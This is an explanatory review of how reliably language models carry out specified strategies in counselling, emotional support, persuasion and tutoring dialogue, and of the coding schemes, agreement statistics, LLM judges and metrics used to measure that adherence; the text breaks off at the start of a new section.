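# How reliably language models follow a specified strategy in therapy, persuasion and other dialogue

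## What does it mean to follow a strategy?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, as do systems that researchers have built for counselling, emotional support and persuasion. The people who build these systems usually want the model to take a particular approach to the conversation, as well as to answer fluently and on topic. A counsellor, for example, might listen before advising, or ask questions instead of telling the client what to do. A developer can instruct a model to do the same, but the model may not comply.

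In motivational interviewing (MI), a counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change instead of supplying them. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, describe a client who keeps failing at a diet but insists on continuing, even if it means never eating another brownie. One clinician replies that the client wants to lose weight badly enough to give up brownies if necessary. Another replies that nobody has to give up a food forever, that people who forbid themselves a favourite food end up eating more of it, and that moderation is a better goal. Moyers and colleagues code the first reply as a complex reflection, with extra credit for building on the client's own talk of change. They code the second as Persuade, one of only two behaviours they count against a clinician's MI. If a model had been prompted to answer with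 a reflection, the second reply would not follow that instruction, even though it is fluent, on topic and sensible.

A *strategy* is the function that a speaker intends an utterance to perform on the listener, as distinct from its topic or wording. *Adherence* is the degree to which a model's output performs the strategy that someone specified. (The term "MI-adherent" is broader and means consistent with motivational interviewing (MI) as a whole.) An output can follow the specified strategy and still be poor, or be good without following it. Miller, Moyers and colleagues (2008) note in *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) Version 2.1* that a counsellor can give excellent advice and still miss the spirit of MI by failing to ask what the client has already thought of.

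### Function and form

The grammatical form of an utterance is a poor guide to its function. Suppose a client who drinks heavily mentions feeling run down. In the coding scheme of Miller and colleagues, a counsellor who replies "Do you think alcohol is affecting your health?" has asked a question, but one who replies "Don't you understand what drinking is doing to your health?" has confronted the client, even though both replies are grammatically questions. Coders also count "Tell me about your smoking" as an open question, although it is an imperative.

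The function of a reply also depends on what came before it. When a client has just said "I think I can do this", the reply "You believe in yourself" is a reflection, because it restates what the client said. If the client had expressed no such confidence, the same reply would be praise.

No coding scheme follows this principle perfectly. Miller and colleagues code "You could ask your friends not to drink at your house" as advice, but "Could you ask your friends not to drink at your house?" as a closed question, though the client hears much the same suggestion. They want coders to avoid inference when counting behaviours, and judging word order takes less inference than judging intent. They also warn against coding from transcripts alone, since tone of voice often distinguishes a reflection from a sarcastic jab. When a chatbot communicates only in text, coders have nothing but the transcript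 to work from.

A *surface constraint* is a requirement that a simple program can verify, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A *strategy-level constraint* is an instruction that the output must perform a given strategy, follow a sequence or mix of strategies, or switch strategy under stated conditions. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), makes a similar distinction between "hard control", which covers length, format and vocabulary, and "soft control", which covers sentiment, style, topic and safety. Strategy is closer to soft control, but identifying it can take more context. A reader can usually tell from a paragraph alone whether it is cheerful or formal, but must see what it responds to before judging whether it is a reflection. Checking strategy therefore requires trained people or an *LLM judge*, a language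 model that labels or scores another model's output.

### Three vocabularies of strategy

Much of the research on emotional support uses eight strategies that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, adapted from the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills. They left out skills they judged too hard for people without professional experience, such as challenging a client's irrational beliefs. To build the ESConv dataset, they paired crowdworkers in live text chats, one with a problem and one as supporter. Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training. The supporter picked a strategy and then wrote a message to carry it out, so each of the supporter's messages was labeled with a strategy. The 2021 paper describes 1,053 conversations, but the released version has 1,300, according to *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies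 within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026).

| ESConv strategy | What the supporter does | Example | Share of supporter messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Helps the person spell out the problem | "Can you talk more about your feelings at that time?" | 20.9% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Rephrases the person's account more concisely | "It sounds that you feel like everyone is ignoring you." | 5.9% |
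| Reflection of feelings | Names what the person feels | "I understand how anxious you are." | 7.8% |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion | "I also don't know what to say to strangers." | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Points to strengths, encourages | "You've done your best and I believe you will get it!" | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes a change without dictating it | "Could you try to take a few deep breaths?" | 15.6% |
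| Information | Offers facts, data or resources | Research linking sleep before an exam to better results | 6.1% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries and anything else | "I am glad to help you!" | 18.1% |

Liu and colleagues arrange these strategies in three stages: exploration, to find out what is wrong; comforting, to show empathy and understanding; and action, to help the person cope. They treat the order as a guide. In the data, questions come mostly early and suggestions mostly later, while reassurance is roughly as common throughout. Certain phrases also tend to appear with certain strategies, such as "it sounds" with restatement and "my" with self-disclosure. Wording is only a clue to strategy, though, because a program that searched for "it sounds" would count "it sounds like you should quit" as restatement when it is advice.

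ESConv is a collection of peer-support conversations. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), a comparison of real and synthetic counselling dialogues, points out that professional norms discourage self-disclosure, which ESConv supporters use in nearly one message in ten. A model trained on ESConv would learn to self-disclose, which a counselling service might want to forbid.

Motivational interviewing has stricter codes. *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a way to build self-directed motivation by talking empathically with clients about their mixed feelings. Practitioners call a client's arguments for changing *change talk* and those for not changing *sustain talk*. The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) sorts counsellor speech into 15 categories, some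 with subtypes. Houck, Moyers and colleagues later revised it in *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*. The 2015 manual, known as the MITI, lists ten behaviours. The table gives the main types from the two schemes.

| MI utterance type | What the counsellor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Invites a wide range of answers | "How might you be able to do that?" |
| Closed question | Asks for a yes, a no or a specific fact | "Did you use heroin this week?" |
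| Simple reflection | Returns the client's meaning, adding little | To "The court sent me here": "That's why you're here." |
| Complex reflection | Adds meaning or emphasis | To the same client: "That's the only reason you're here." |
| Affirm | Credits a strength or an effort | "You're a very resourceful person." |
| Emphasise autonomy | Leaves the decision with the client | "It's your decision whether you quit or not." |
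| Seek collaboration | Shares power over the session | "How can I help you with this?" |
| Give information | States facts neutrally | "Boredom is a common trigger for drug use." |
| Advise without permission | Offers a solution unasked | "Consider buying more fruits and vegetables when you shop." |
| Confront | Disagrees, blames or shames | "You knew you'd lose your license and you drove anyway." |

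An unprompted suggestion is ordinary good practice in ESConv's action stage but counts against the counsellor in MI. The reply about moderation and brownies would have followed the model's instructions if they had asked for a suggestion. Any claim about adherence therefore has to specify what the model was supposed to adhere to.

A common set of persuasion strategies comes from *Persuasion for Good* (2019), in which one person tries to persuade another to give to charity. *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020) divides its ten strategies into seven appeals, which aim to influence the decision to donate, and three inquiries, which use questions to make the talk more personal. Explaining how many meals a dollar buys is a logical appeal, describing one hungry child to stir pity or guilt is an emotional appeal, and mentioning that the organisation is highly rated is a credibility appeal. A persuader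 using the foot-in-the-door technique first asks for ten cents, then asks for more. One who says "I will donate $2 myself" is self-modelling, and one who asks whether the other person has heard of the charity is making a source-related inquiry. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026), which uses nearly the same list, also includes the personal story, told to motivate a donation. In ESConv, a supporter might tell the same story to show empathy, and it would count as self-disclosure.

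### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

An instruction can name the strategy, or it can leave the model to find one that fits. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, write the second case as two steps. With *S* for the strategy and *R* for the response:

*S* ~ P(*S* | context)

*R* ~ P(*R* | context, *S*)

The sign "~" means "drawn from", and the bar means "given". The context is the conversation so far plus whatever the system knows about the person. The first step is *strategy selection*, which means choosing a strategy that suits the current point in the conversation. The model gives each available strategy a probability, perhaps 0.5 for a question, 0.3 for a reflection and the rest for others, and draws one. The second step is *strategy realisation*, which means writing text that performs the chosen or assigned strategy. This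 text depends on both the context and the strategy.

Liu and colleagues trained a single model to produce a strategy label and then the message, by putting a label in front of every supporter message in the training data. Sun and colleagues get a similar effect by prompting, with motivational interviewing (MI) codes as the labels. Other designs use a *strategy planner*, a separate component that picks the strategy and passes it to the model that writes the reply. *Move by Move* (2026), a study of how LLMs conduct psychotherapy, traces this two-stage scheme through several years of earlier work. *PsyProbe* (2026) presents a counselling system with a step in between. The system chooses a type of utterance, drafts a small plan for it (a goal, points to cover and hints on tone), and then writes the reply.

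Liu and colleagues tested the first step, choosing a strategy, on its own. People chatted with two versions of one fine-tuned model. One version used the strategy it predicted, and the other drew a strategy at random, in the proportions found in ESConv. Both versions used the same component to turn the strategy label into words. Over 100 conversations, participants preferred the version with predicted strategies 56 times and the random one 36 times, with 8 ties. Timing alone therefore made a modest difference.

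Preference votes like these don't test the second step. In a sample conversation from the same paper, the model selects "reflection of feelings" for a user worn out by a friend's drinking. It tells the user that it understands the exhaustion, then adds reassurance in the same sentence, saying it thinks the user can get through this. Whether that reply follows the strategy depends on whether the instruction was to include a reflection or to give only a reflection. Human supporters also combine strategies. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* finds two or more in 17.7% of ESConv's supporter turns. But a reply that reflects the feeling well and then gives advice violates an instruction like "reflect the feeling without advising".

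If a test measures only how often the listener gets the right strategy, a developer can't tell whether the model needs to get better at selecting strategies or at carrying them out. Suppose a model selects the right strategy in 60% of turns and carries it out in 90% of those. The listener then gets the right strategy in 54% of turns (0.6 × 0.9). Carrying it out perfectly would raise that only to 60%, whereas selecting correctly in 90% of turns would raise it to 81%. If a therapist or developer names the strategy in advance, the model doesn't have to select one, and the relevant figure is the 90%, provided the model carries out assigned strategies as well as those it selects correctly itself.

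Some strategies are harder to perform than others. *Latent-IM* (2026) reports on speech models in which a controller predicts the next conversational move and then steers the model's internal activity towards it. Better selection did not always produce better control, because steering could not always bring about the moves that the controller predicted most confidently. Pressure to be brief also made some moves less likely to happen. When the researchers pushed the model to keep its explanations short, the rate at which it actually explained fell from 0.76 to 0.28.

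The 60% figure also depends on there being a right answer, but often several strategies would do, and trained human coders do not always agree even on which strategy an utterance uses. A model's selection errors are also unevenly spread. Models tend to fall back on a few strategies whatever the context, a tendency that Kang and colleagues call *preference bias* and measure by the spread of a model's preferences.

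### Four kinds of constraint

Instructions about strategy differ in how much of a conversation they govern, and the MI manuals supply an example of nearly every kind.

The simplest instruction specifies one strategy for one turn, such as answering a client with a reflection. A judge can check whether the model followed it by reading the client's last few remarks and the reply.

Some strategies are planned sequences, with steps in a set order. In the elicit-provide-elicit routine from motivational interviewing (MI), the counsellor asks what a pregnant client already knows about alcohol, gives the medical recommendation, and then asks what the client makes of it. ESConv's three stages are a looser sequence. A model can word every turn well and still get the order wrong, for example by giving the information before asking the first question. Errors also compound. If a model carries out each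 of three steps 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole routine about 73% of the time.

A strategy can specify an overall mix of moves, which sets their proportions but not their order. Moyers and colleagues, for example, suggest two reflections per question as a threshold for good practice and one per question for fair practice. They base these thresholds on expert opinion and say that data to validate them are still lacking. A ratio can only be judged over a whole session, so a model that only asks questions fails to follow the strategy even if each question is excellent.

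The most demanding kind is a rule that depends on what the other person says. MI permits advice once the client has asked for it or agreed to hear it, or when the counsellor words it so that the client is free to ignore it. According to the manual, permission can last for several minutes, but it may lapse if the counsellor changes the subject or starts prescribing a plan, so advice that was allowed at minute four can break the rule at minute nine. To follow this rule, a model has to detect when the client gives permission, keep track of it and detect when it has lapsed. Testing this requires a conversation partner who reacts, so researchers often use a *simulated user*, a language model playing the client, listener or opponent.

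Everything beyond the single turn also gives adherence time to decay. Its loss as a conversation grows longer goes by the name of *drift*.

### How training might work against the instruction

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a language model's internal numbers on an enormous body of text until the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) well. Liang and colleagues express the probability of a generated text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. An instruction such as "reply with a reflection" adds a condition to each of those probabilities. It makes reflective words more likely, but it does not prevent the model from giving advice in the second sentence if advice is what usually comes next.

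A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Instruction tuning improves this through *supervised fine-tuning*, further training in which the model learns to imitate example responses to instructions. In the next stage, preference training, people or another model standing in for them compare candidate replies to the same prompt, and *preference optimisation* raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Some developers do this by reinforcement learning against a reward score, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

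People who compare replies from a general assistant mostly prefer the ones that help, which usually means offering a solution. Liang and colleagues define helpfulness as solving specific problems or offering necessary information. In their example, a user calls somebody's child stupid, and the more helpful reply tells the user not to say that and proposes to find a solution. That seems reasonable for a general assistant, but a motivational interviewing (MI) coder would probably mark telling the user not to say that as a confrontation.

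If raters reward advice, information and reassurance across millions of ordinary requests, the model may learn to produce them whenever someone describes a problem. An instruction to only reflect would then conflict with that habit, and the model would write something like the brownie reply. Liang and colleagues describe a related, more general "dual challenge" of obeying the control condition while keeping the text helpful, fluent and varied.

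This is only a hypothesis, and there are two reasons to doubt it. Preference training also rewards doing what the prompt asks, so a rater who saw the instruction to reflect should have rated advice lower. Models could also have learned to give advice in pretraining, because people on the internet often respond to each other's troubles with advice. A fair test would give one model the same strategy instructions before and after preference training and compare how often it followed them.

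## How can adherence be measured?

To compare a model's adherence before and after preference training, researchers have to decide whether each reply performs the strategy. They have used trained human coders, classifiers, LLM judges, counts of marker words, and comparison with a human-written reply. These methods can give very different figures for the same conversations, so an adherence rate means little unless the reader knows which method the researchers used.

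### Trained coders

The most established method is for trained people to label a recording or transcript using a clinical manual. With the MITI, a coder splits each clinician turn into *utterances* (complete thoughts) and gives each one at most one code. For example, Moyers and colleagues split "You are worried about your drinking; has this been a problem before?" into a reflection and a question. If a model was instructed only to reflect but added advice at the end, the coder would record the advice separately.

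The coder also scores the whole segment from 1 to 5 on empathy, partnership, encouraging change talk and softening sustain talk. These scores capture things that counting misses. Suppose a client isn't ready to check their blood sugar every day but could do it once a week. A clinician might reply "One change you're considering is checking weekly" or "It's really hard to get that test in every day". Both replies are reflections and would satisfy an instruction to reflect, but the second scores lower under the manual because it dwells on an obstacle to change.

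The MITI manual gives coders defaults for when they are unsure. If they can't decide between persuasion and neutral information, they code information. If they can't decide between a confrontation and a reflection, they code nothing. These rules make coders more consistent, but they also mean that borderline cases don't count against a model that has been told not to persuade.

The MITI is a shorter code derived from the MISC. A coder needs only one pass through a 20-minute segment, according to *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a web page from CASAA, the New Mexico research centre that developed both codes. Unlike the MISC, the MITI leaves out the client's change talk, so a coder can use it to record whether a counsellor asked for reasons to change but not whether the client gave any.

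Both codes were designed for human speakers, and long chatbot replies may score higher than they should. The MITI allows one reflection code per turn and counts it as complex if any reflection in the turn is complex, so a longer turn has more chances to qualify. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, had models write alternative counsellor turns for 34 real clinical sessions. About 96% of the models' reflections were complex, against 39% of the psychiatrist's. But the three models' median reply lengths ranged from 27 to 46 words, compared with 7 for the psychiatrist, which could explain some of the gap. Jha and colleagues penalised wordiness in their overall ranking, but not in the percentage of complex reflections.

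At each turn, they gave the model the human counsellor's earlier turns rather than its own. This keeps the transcript coherent, but it means the scores describe single replies and cannot reveal drift over a conversation.

### How far coders agree

Coders who share a manual still disagree, and the percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading. If nearly every reply is a reflection, two coders will agree most of the time even if neither is paying attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

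κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa corrects the agreement between coders for chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders each label 90 of 100 replies as reflections, and their labels match on 86 replies. Random labelling in those proportions would produce about 82 matches (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, which is poor. If each had labelled 50 replies as reflections, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two coders, and weighted kappa counts near misses on a rating scale as partial agreement.

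Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead and equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the replies. In the first example alpha is 0.23, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of coders, with missing labels, and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. For counts and ratings, researchers more often report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between sessions rather than from the coders.

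Published figures for agreement between MI coders vary a lot by code. AnnoMI is a public collection of counselling transcripts, mostly from demonstration videos, with expert labels. Ten expert coders labelled the same seven transcripts, and *Evaluating motivational interview quality using large language models and hidden Markov models* gives their Fleiss' kappa as 0.74 for what the therapist did but only 0.47 for whether the client's words favoured change. If experts often disagree about whether a client has just argued against changing, they will also disagree about whether a conditional instruction for that situation applied.

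*Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention* breaks agreement down further. Two raters coded recordings of weight-loss advisers with an earlier version of the MITI:

| Adviser's behaviour | Rater 1's average count | Rater 2's average count | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 12.3 | 9.1 | 0.86 |
| Simple reflection | 5.1 | 5.4 | 0.83 |
| Closed question | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.65 |
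| Complex reflection | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Open question | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.53 |
| Behaviour that goes against MI | 8.2 | 4.8 | 0.37 |

The raters agreed least about violations, which are what a developer would most want to count after telling a model not to advise or confront. Agreement on violations was 0.37, but this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.74). Rater 2 found 41% fewer violations than rater 1 in the same recordings, so a similar drop after fine-tuning a model could be due entirely to a change of coder.

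Agreement between coders is harder to reach, and harder to estimate, when a behaviour is rare. Jha and colleagues found good to excellent agreement on most MITI codes but not on rarer ones such as seeking collaboration. Their models rarely confronted anyone, so the researchers added 15 transcripts in which one model played a directive therapist, so that the coders would have some violations to code.

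Disagreement between experts limits what any automatic score can show. If two experts reach a kappa of 0.6 with each other, a classifier that reaches 0.6 with one of them may be as good as a second expert. One that reaches 0.9 has probably learned that expert's habits, including the ones other experts would dispute.

MI figures may not carry over to persuasion, where the categories overlap in different ways. A persuader who describes meeting one hungry child is both telling a personal story and making an emotional appeal, so coders who must choose one label could reasonably choose either.

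### Classifiers and LLM judges

Hand coding is slow, so researchers automate it. One way is to train a classifier, usually a fairly small language model, on utterances that people have labelled. The classifier can then label thousands of replies cheaply and consistently. But it learns whatever wording tends to go with each label, so it can mislabel a reply that carries out a strategy in unfamiliar words. It also learns little about labels that are rare in its training data.

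A classifier also inherits any weakness in its labels. AnnoMI labels sessions as high or low quality based on how the original video-makers described them, in titles such as "How NOT to do Motivational Interviewing". Actors demonstrating bad counselling tend to make it obvious, so a classifier that separates these sessions well may still miss the milder lapses of a polite chatbot.

An LLM judge needs no training examples, because the researcher puts the definitions in its prompt. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (2025) describes one such judge, AutoMISC, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With one prompt, the model splits a turn into utterances. With another, it uses up to five previous turns as context to sort each counsellor utterance into one of five groups: reflection, question, other MI-consistent behaviour, MI-inconsistent behaviour, or none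 of these. The researchers compared its labels with those of four people on 821 utterances. For counsellor utterances, its agreement with the two MI experts, measured by kappa, was 0.63 and 0.58, towards the low end of the 0.55 to 0.81 range across all pairs of raters.

That is respectable, but it applies to broad groups, so it doesn't show that AutoMISC could distinguish a simple reflection from a complex one, or advice from a confrontation. The check also probably contained too few violations to show how many the judge misses. AutoMISC rated 98% of the chatbot's behaviour as MI-consistent, so if the ten transcripts in the check were typical, only about a dozen of their 580 counsellor utterances would have been violations. Because the judge's miss rate is unknown, the chatbot's 98% is weak evidence that it follows MI better than the human counsellors in a set of high-quality demonstrations,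 who scored 92%.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) had two LLM judges from different model families rate replies to clients who were arguing against change. The judges scored each reply from 0 to 3 on *goal persistence* (whether it kept the possibility of change open) and *relational attunement* (whether it respected the client's position). At first they often disagreed about whether a reply had kept the possibility of change open at all, with a kappa of 0.33. Chen and colleagues then required the judges to quote the words that did so, and to give a low score if there were none. Kappa rose to 0.60, and weighted kappa for goal persistence on the full scale rose from 0.45 to 0.73.

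Three people with two years of counselling training agreed with each other much less than the language-model judges did. Their average weighted kappa was 0.13 for goal persistence and 0.42 for attunement. One of them gave high persistence scores to pushy replies, a confusion the scale was meant to avoid. The judges' greater consistency does not show that they were more accurate, because two language models trained on similar text could share the same misreading. Chen and colleagues checked one judge against the three humans' combined ratings, and agreement was only 0.38 for persistence and 0.54 for attunement.

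It did better when it only had to pick the better of two replies. The human majority agreed with its choice in 76% of decided cases for persistence and 71% for attunement. Comparisons like these can show that one model adheres better than another, but not how often either model follows the instruction.

### Overlap with a reference reply

Researchers can also measure adherence without defining the strategy. They take a real transcript, ask the model to write the therapist's next turn, and measure how similar it is to what the human therapist said. *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* does this with counselling transcripts from public websites, computing similarity once for each therapist turn.

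The standard measures come from machine translation and summarisation. In its simplest form, BLEU is the share of the model's words that also appear in the reference, with a penalty for very short replies. ROUGE is the share of the reference's words that the model reproduced. Both can count matching phrases instead of single words.

Examples in the MITI manual show why word overlap with a reference reply is a poor test of strategy. A client complains of being told what to do by people who don't understand how hard things are. Moyers and colleagues code both "You are angry and frustrated" and "It's hard for people around you to get it" as complex reflections. The replies share only the word "you". If the first were the reference, the second would reproduce one of its five words and get a ROUGE score of 0.2, even though both use the same strategy.

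Another client is exasperated by her mother. "You're having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants" is a reflection, while "Are you having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants?" is a question. The question contains 11 of the reflection's 12 words, so its word-overlap score is 0.92. A model told to reflect would therefore score far better by asking this question than by writing a good reflection in its own words.

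BERTScore, a newer measure, compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so synonyms can count as similar. It still measures whether two replies have similar content, so a piece of advice can score well when compared with a reflection about the same problem.

These scores can miss differences that experts notice. Sun and colleagues compared replies written with and without an MI strategy in the prompt. On AnnoMI, GPT-4's ROUGE score was 11.2 in both cases, and its BERTScore rose only from 84.1 to 85.5. MI experts judged that the strategy guided the replies significantly more when it was in the prompt. A low overlap score might still indicate that a model has gone badly off topic, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the strategy.

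### MisconceptDialogue

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *MisconceptDialogue*, show how much the choice of measure can matter. They had five open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, tutor a simulated student in mathematics. The student was GPT-5-mini, prompted to hold a particular misconception. Each tutor's prompt assigned one of five strategies:

- Socratic questioning, which guides the student to discover the answer
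- direct instruction, which states the rule
- counterexample, which gives a case where the student's idea fails
- analogy, which links the problem to something familiar
- cognitive conflict, which exposes a contradiction in the student's reasoning

Each tutor used each strategy on 30 scenarios for each of three kinds of misconception (factual, procedural and conceptual), making 2,250 dialogues. After the tutoring, the student tried a new problem, and the dialogue counted as a success if the student solved it. The main results therefore measure how often students solved the new problem, not how well tutors followed the strategy.

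Lee and colleagues scored the same dialogues in several ways. When a program looked for an exact match with the correct answer, the success rate was 42.1%. Extracting the number and allowing a small tolerance raised it to 45.8%. With GPT-5-mini as the LLM judge, it was 81.3%. LLM judges from Anthropic and Google gave rates of 75.4% and 78.2%, so the high figure wasn't specific to one company's model.

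In 949 dialogues, the student failed the exact match but passed the GPT-5-mini judge. In 222 of these, the numerical check also found the right answer, so the exact match had failed because of formatting. In the other 727, the judge accepted a paraphrase or sound reasoning. Its prompt allowed arithmetic mistakes if the student understood the concept. The two methods therefore measured different things, and a school that cares about correct answers might prefer the lower figure.

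On 100 of the more coherent dialogues, human annotators passed 88, close to the judge's 89 and well above the 52 that passed by exact match. However, the annotators, like the judge, were told to look for understanding and not just the right number. Their agreement shows that the judge applied that standard well, but not that the standard is the right one.

Changing the scoring method moved the success rate by 39 percentage points, whereas the average results for the five strategies differed by at most 6.7 points under the LLM judge. Perhaps the strategies work equally well, or perhaps the simulated student learns from almost any tutoring. The student usually failed without tutoring, solving only 6.6% of the problems when it held the misconception. But in a separate experiment, tutors given the wrong description of the misconception succeeded 80.8% of the time, compared with 76.6% for those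 given the right one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The student's success evidently revealed little about whether the tutor had used what it was told.

The tutors might also have failed to follow their assigned strategies. To check, Lee and colleagues listed seven to nine marker words or phrases for each strategy. The Socratic list included "why", "how" and question marks, and the direct instruction list included "the rule is" and "remember that". They then calculated what share of the markers in each dialogue belonged to the assigned strategy.

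| Assigned strategy | Own-marker ratio | Own markers per dialogue | Other strategies' markers per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic questioning | 0.616 | 25.8 | 15.7 |
| Cognitive conflict | 0.325 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| Analogy | 0.225 | 10.2 | 36.9 |
| Counterexample | 0.101 | 4.2 | 37.8 |
| Direct instruction | 0.099 | 2.6 | 24.3 |

When the tutor was supposed to instruct directly, about nine in ten markers belonged to other strategies. This may reflect poor adherence, but marker counts are too crude to prove it. A tutor can state a rule without saying "the rule is", and almost any tutor asks questions. The ratio of 0.616 doesn't prove Socratic teaching either, since "What is the answer?" contains two Socratic markers but doesn't guide the student.

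Lee and colleagues take a chi-squared test on these counts (χ² = 16,292) as confirmation that the strategies can be distinguished by their language. The test compares each observed count, *O*, with the count expected if two variables were unrelated, *E*, and adds up (*O* − *E*)²/*E* over every cell of a table. The table here appears to have a row for each strategy, with one column for that strategy's markers and one for markers of the other strategies. Recomputing the statistic this way from the published averages gives about 16,400, close to the reported value.

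A large value in such a table means that the own-marker ratio differs between strategies, as 0.616 and 0.099 do, not that the ratios are high. If tutors had followed all five strategies closely, with a ratio of 0.9 for each, the statistic would have been zero.

A tutor that ignored its instructions could also produce a large value. If it kept asking questions whatever strategy it was assigned, so that 60% of its markers were Socratic and 10% came from each of the other lists, its own-marker ratio would be 0.6 when assigned Socratic questioning and 0.1 when assigned anything else. Over thousands of markers, that difference would be highly significant.

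A better test would compare the full mix of markers under each assigned strategy. The averages suggest that the instructions had some effect, because direct instruction dialogues contain about 27 markers in total and the others more than 41. But the test would show only that the tutors behaved differently under different strategies. If a tutor is told to stop asking questions and asks six instead of ten, it has changed its behaviour without following the instruction. Someone would have to judge the tutors' turns against a definition of each strategy to find out whether they followed it.

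### Correcting for errors

If researchers know how often a classifier or judge makes mistakes, they can estimate the true adherence rate from the observed one. They need two figures. *Sensitivity* (*s*) is the share of adherent replies that the classifier correctly passes. The *false-positive rate* (*f*) is the share of non-adherent replies that it wrongly passes. If the true adherence rate is *T*, the observed rate is:

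observed = *sT* + *f*(1 − *T*)

Rearranging gives:

*T* = (observed − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.94 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, and it passes 59.4% of a model's replies. The estimated true adherence rate is (0.594 − 0.01) / (0.94 − 0.01), or about 0.63. At that rate, 1,000 replies would include about 628 adherent ones. The classifier would pass about 590 of those and about 4 of the other 372, which matches the observed 59.4%.

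The correction is small here because the assumed error rates are low, but its accuracy depends on those assumptions. If the false-positive rate were 0.10, the same observed figure would imply a true rate of 0.59. With a false-positive rate of 0.01 and a sensitivity of 0.80, the true rate would be 0.74.

Estimates corrected for a judge's errors can be unreliable, as data from Lee and colleagues show, although their judge assessed the student's success rather than strategy. On the 100 more coherent dialogues, GPT-5-mini wrongly failed 1 of the 88 students that humans passed and wrongly passed 2 of the 12 that they failed, giving a sensitivity of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.17. On 100 borderline dialogues, the published totals imply that it wrongly failed 6 of 75 and wrongly passed 4 of 25, giving rates of 0.92 and 0.16. Correcting the overall success rate of 81.3% with the first pair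 of rates lowers it to 79%, while using the second pair raises it to 86%. The first false-positive rate is also based on only 12 dialogues.

The false-positive rate is easy to neglect because estimating it requires many examples that should fail. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues asked models to spot mistakes in students' answers. On two datasets that contained only wrong answers, all five models seemed to improve when they saw more of the conversation. On a dataset that also contained right answers, all five got worse, because the extra context made them more likely to call any answer wrong. Similarly, a judge that passes every reply would look perfect on a test set containing only adherent replies.

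The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same for every model and strategy being compared. If a judge is more lenient towards long replies, it will overrate a model that writes them, and applying the same correction to every model won't remove that advantage.

### When the judge and the model learn from the same data

Labelled counselling data is scarce, so a developer might use a large model to write thousands of example replies for each strategy. The developer could use some of these to fine-tune a counselling model and the rest to train the classifier that grades it. This is circular, because the counselling model and the classifier would both learn each strategy from the large model's examples, whether or not those examples show it correctly.

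Suppose the large model tends to add advice to its reflections, as in "It sounds like you're exhausted. Maybe try going to bed earlier." The counselling model learns to do the same, and the classifier learns to label such replies as reflections. Measured adherence could then approach 100% even if an MI coder recorded unrequested advice in every turn.

Testing the classifier on new synthetic examples won't reveal the problem, because those examples contain the same mistake. The classifier may agree with 94% of the large model's labels, but 0.94 isn't the sensitivity needed for the correction. To estimate that sensitivity, people would have to label a sample of the counselling model's own replies.

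A milder version of this problem arises when the same model writes the replies and labels them. GPT-4o powered both the smoking chatbot and AutoMISC, so any error it makes about MI could affect both the replies and their labels. The comparison with human experts offers some protection, but it covered only ten of the 106 conversations.

Chen and colleagues took more elaborate precautions. They used a different model family to generate candidate replies, label the training data and judge the results, and the final judge didn't know which version of a model had written each reply. Their main results hardly changed when they swapped the families' jobs, so the results probably didn't depend on one model's quirks. But different model families learn from much of the same internet text, so using several can't rule out a mistake they all share.

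## Can models carry out a therapeutic strategy on request?

The most direct test would assign a model one strategy per turn and have trained coders record how often its replies carried out the assigned strategy. Researchers have mostly run similar tests, in which the model names a strategy before it writes, one model assigns strategies to another, or the prompt describes a whole therapeutic method. These instructions clearly change what models write, but the experiments don't produce a simple adherence rate, and results differ a lot between strategies. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

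### Naming the strategy before writing

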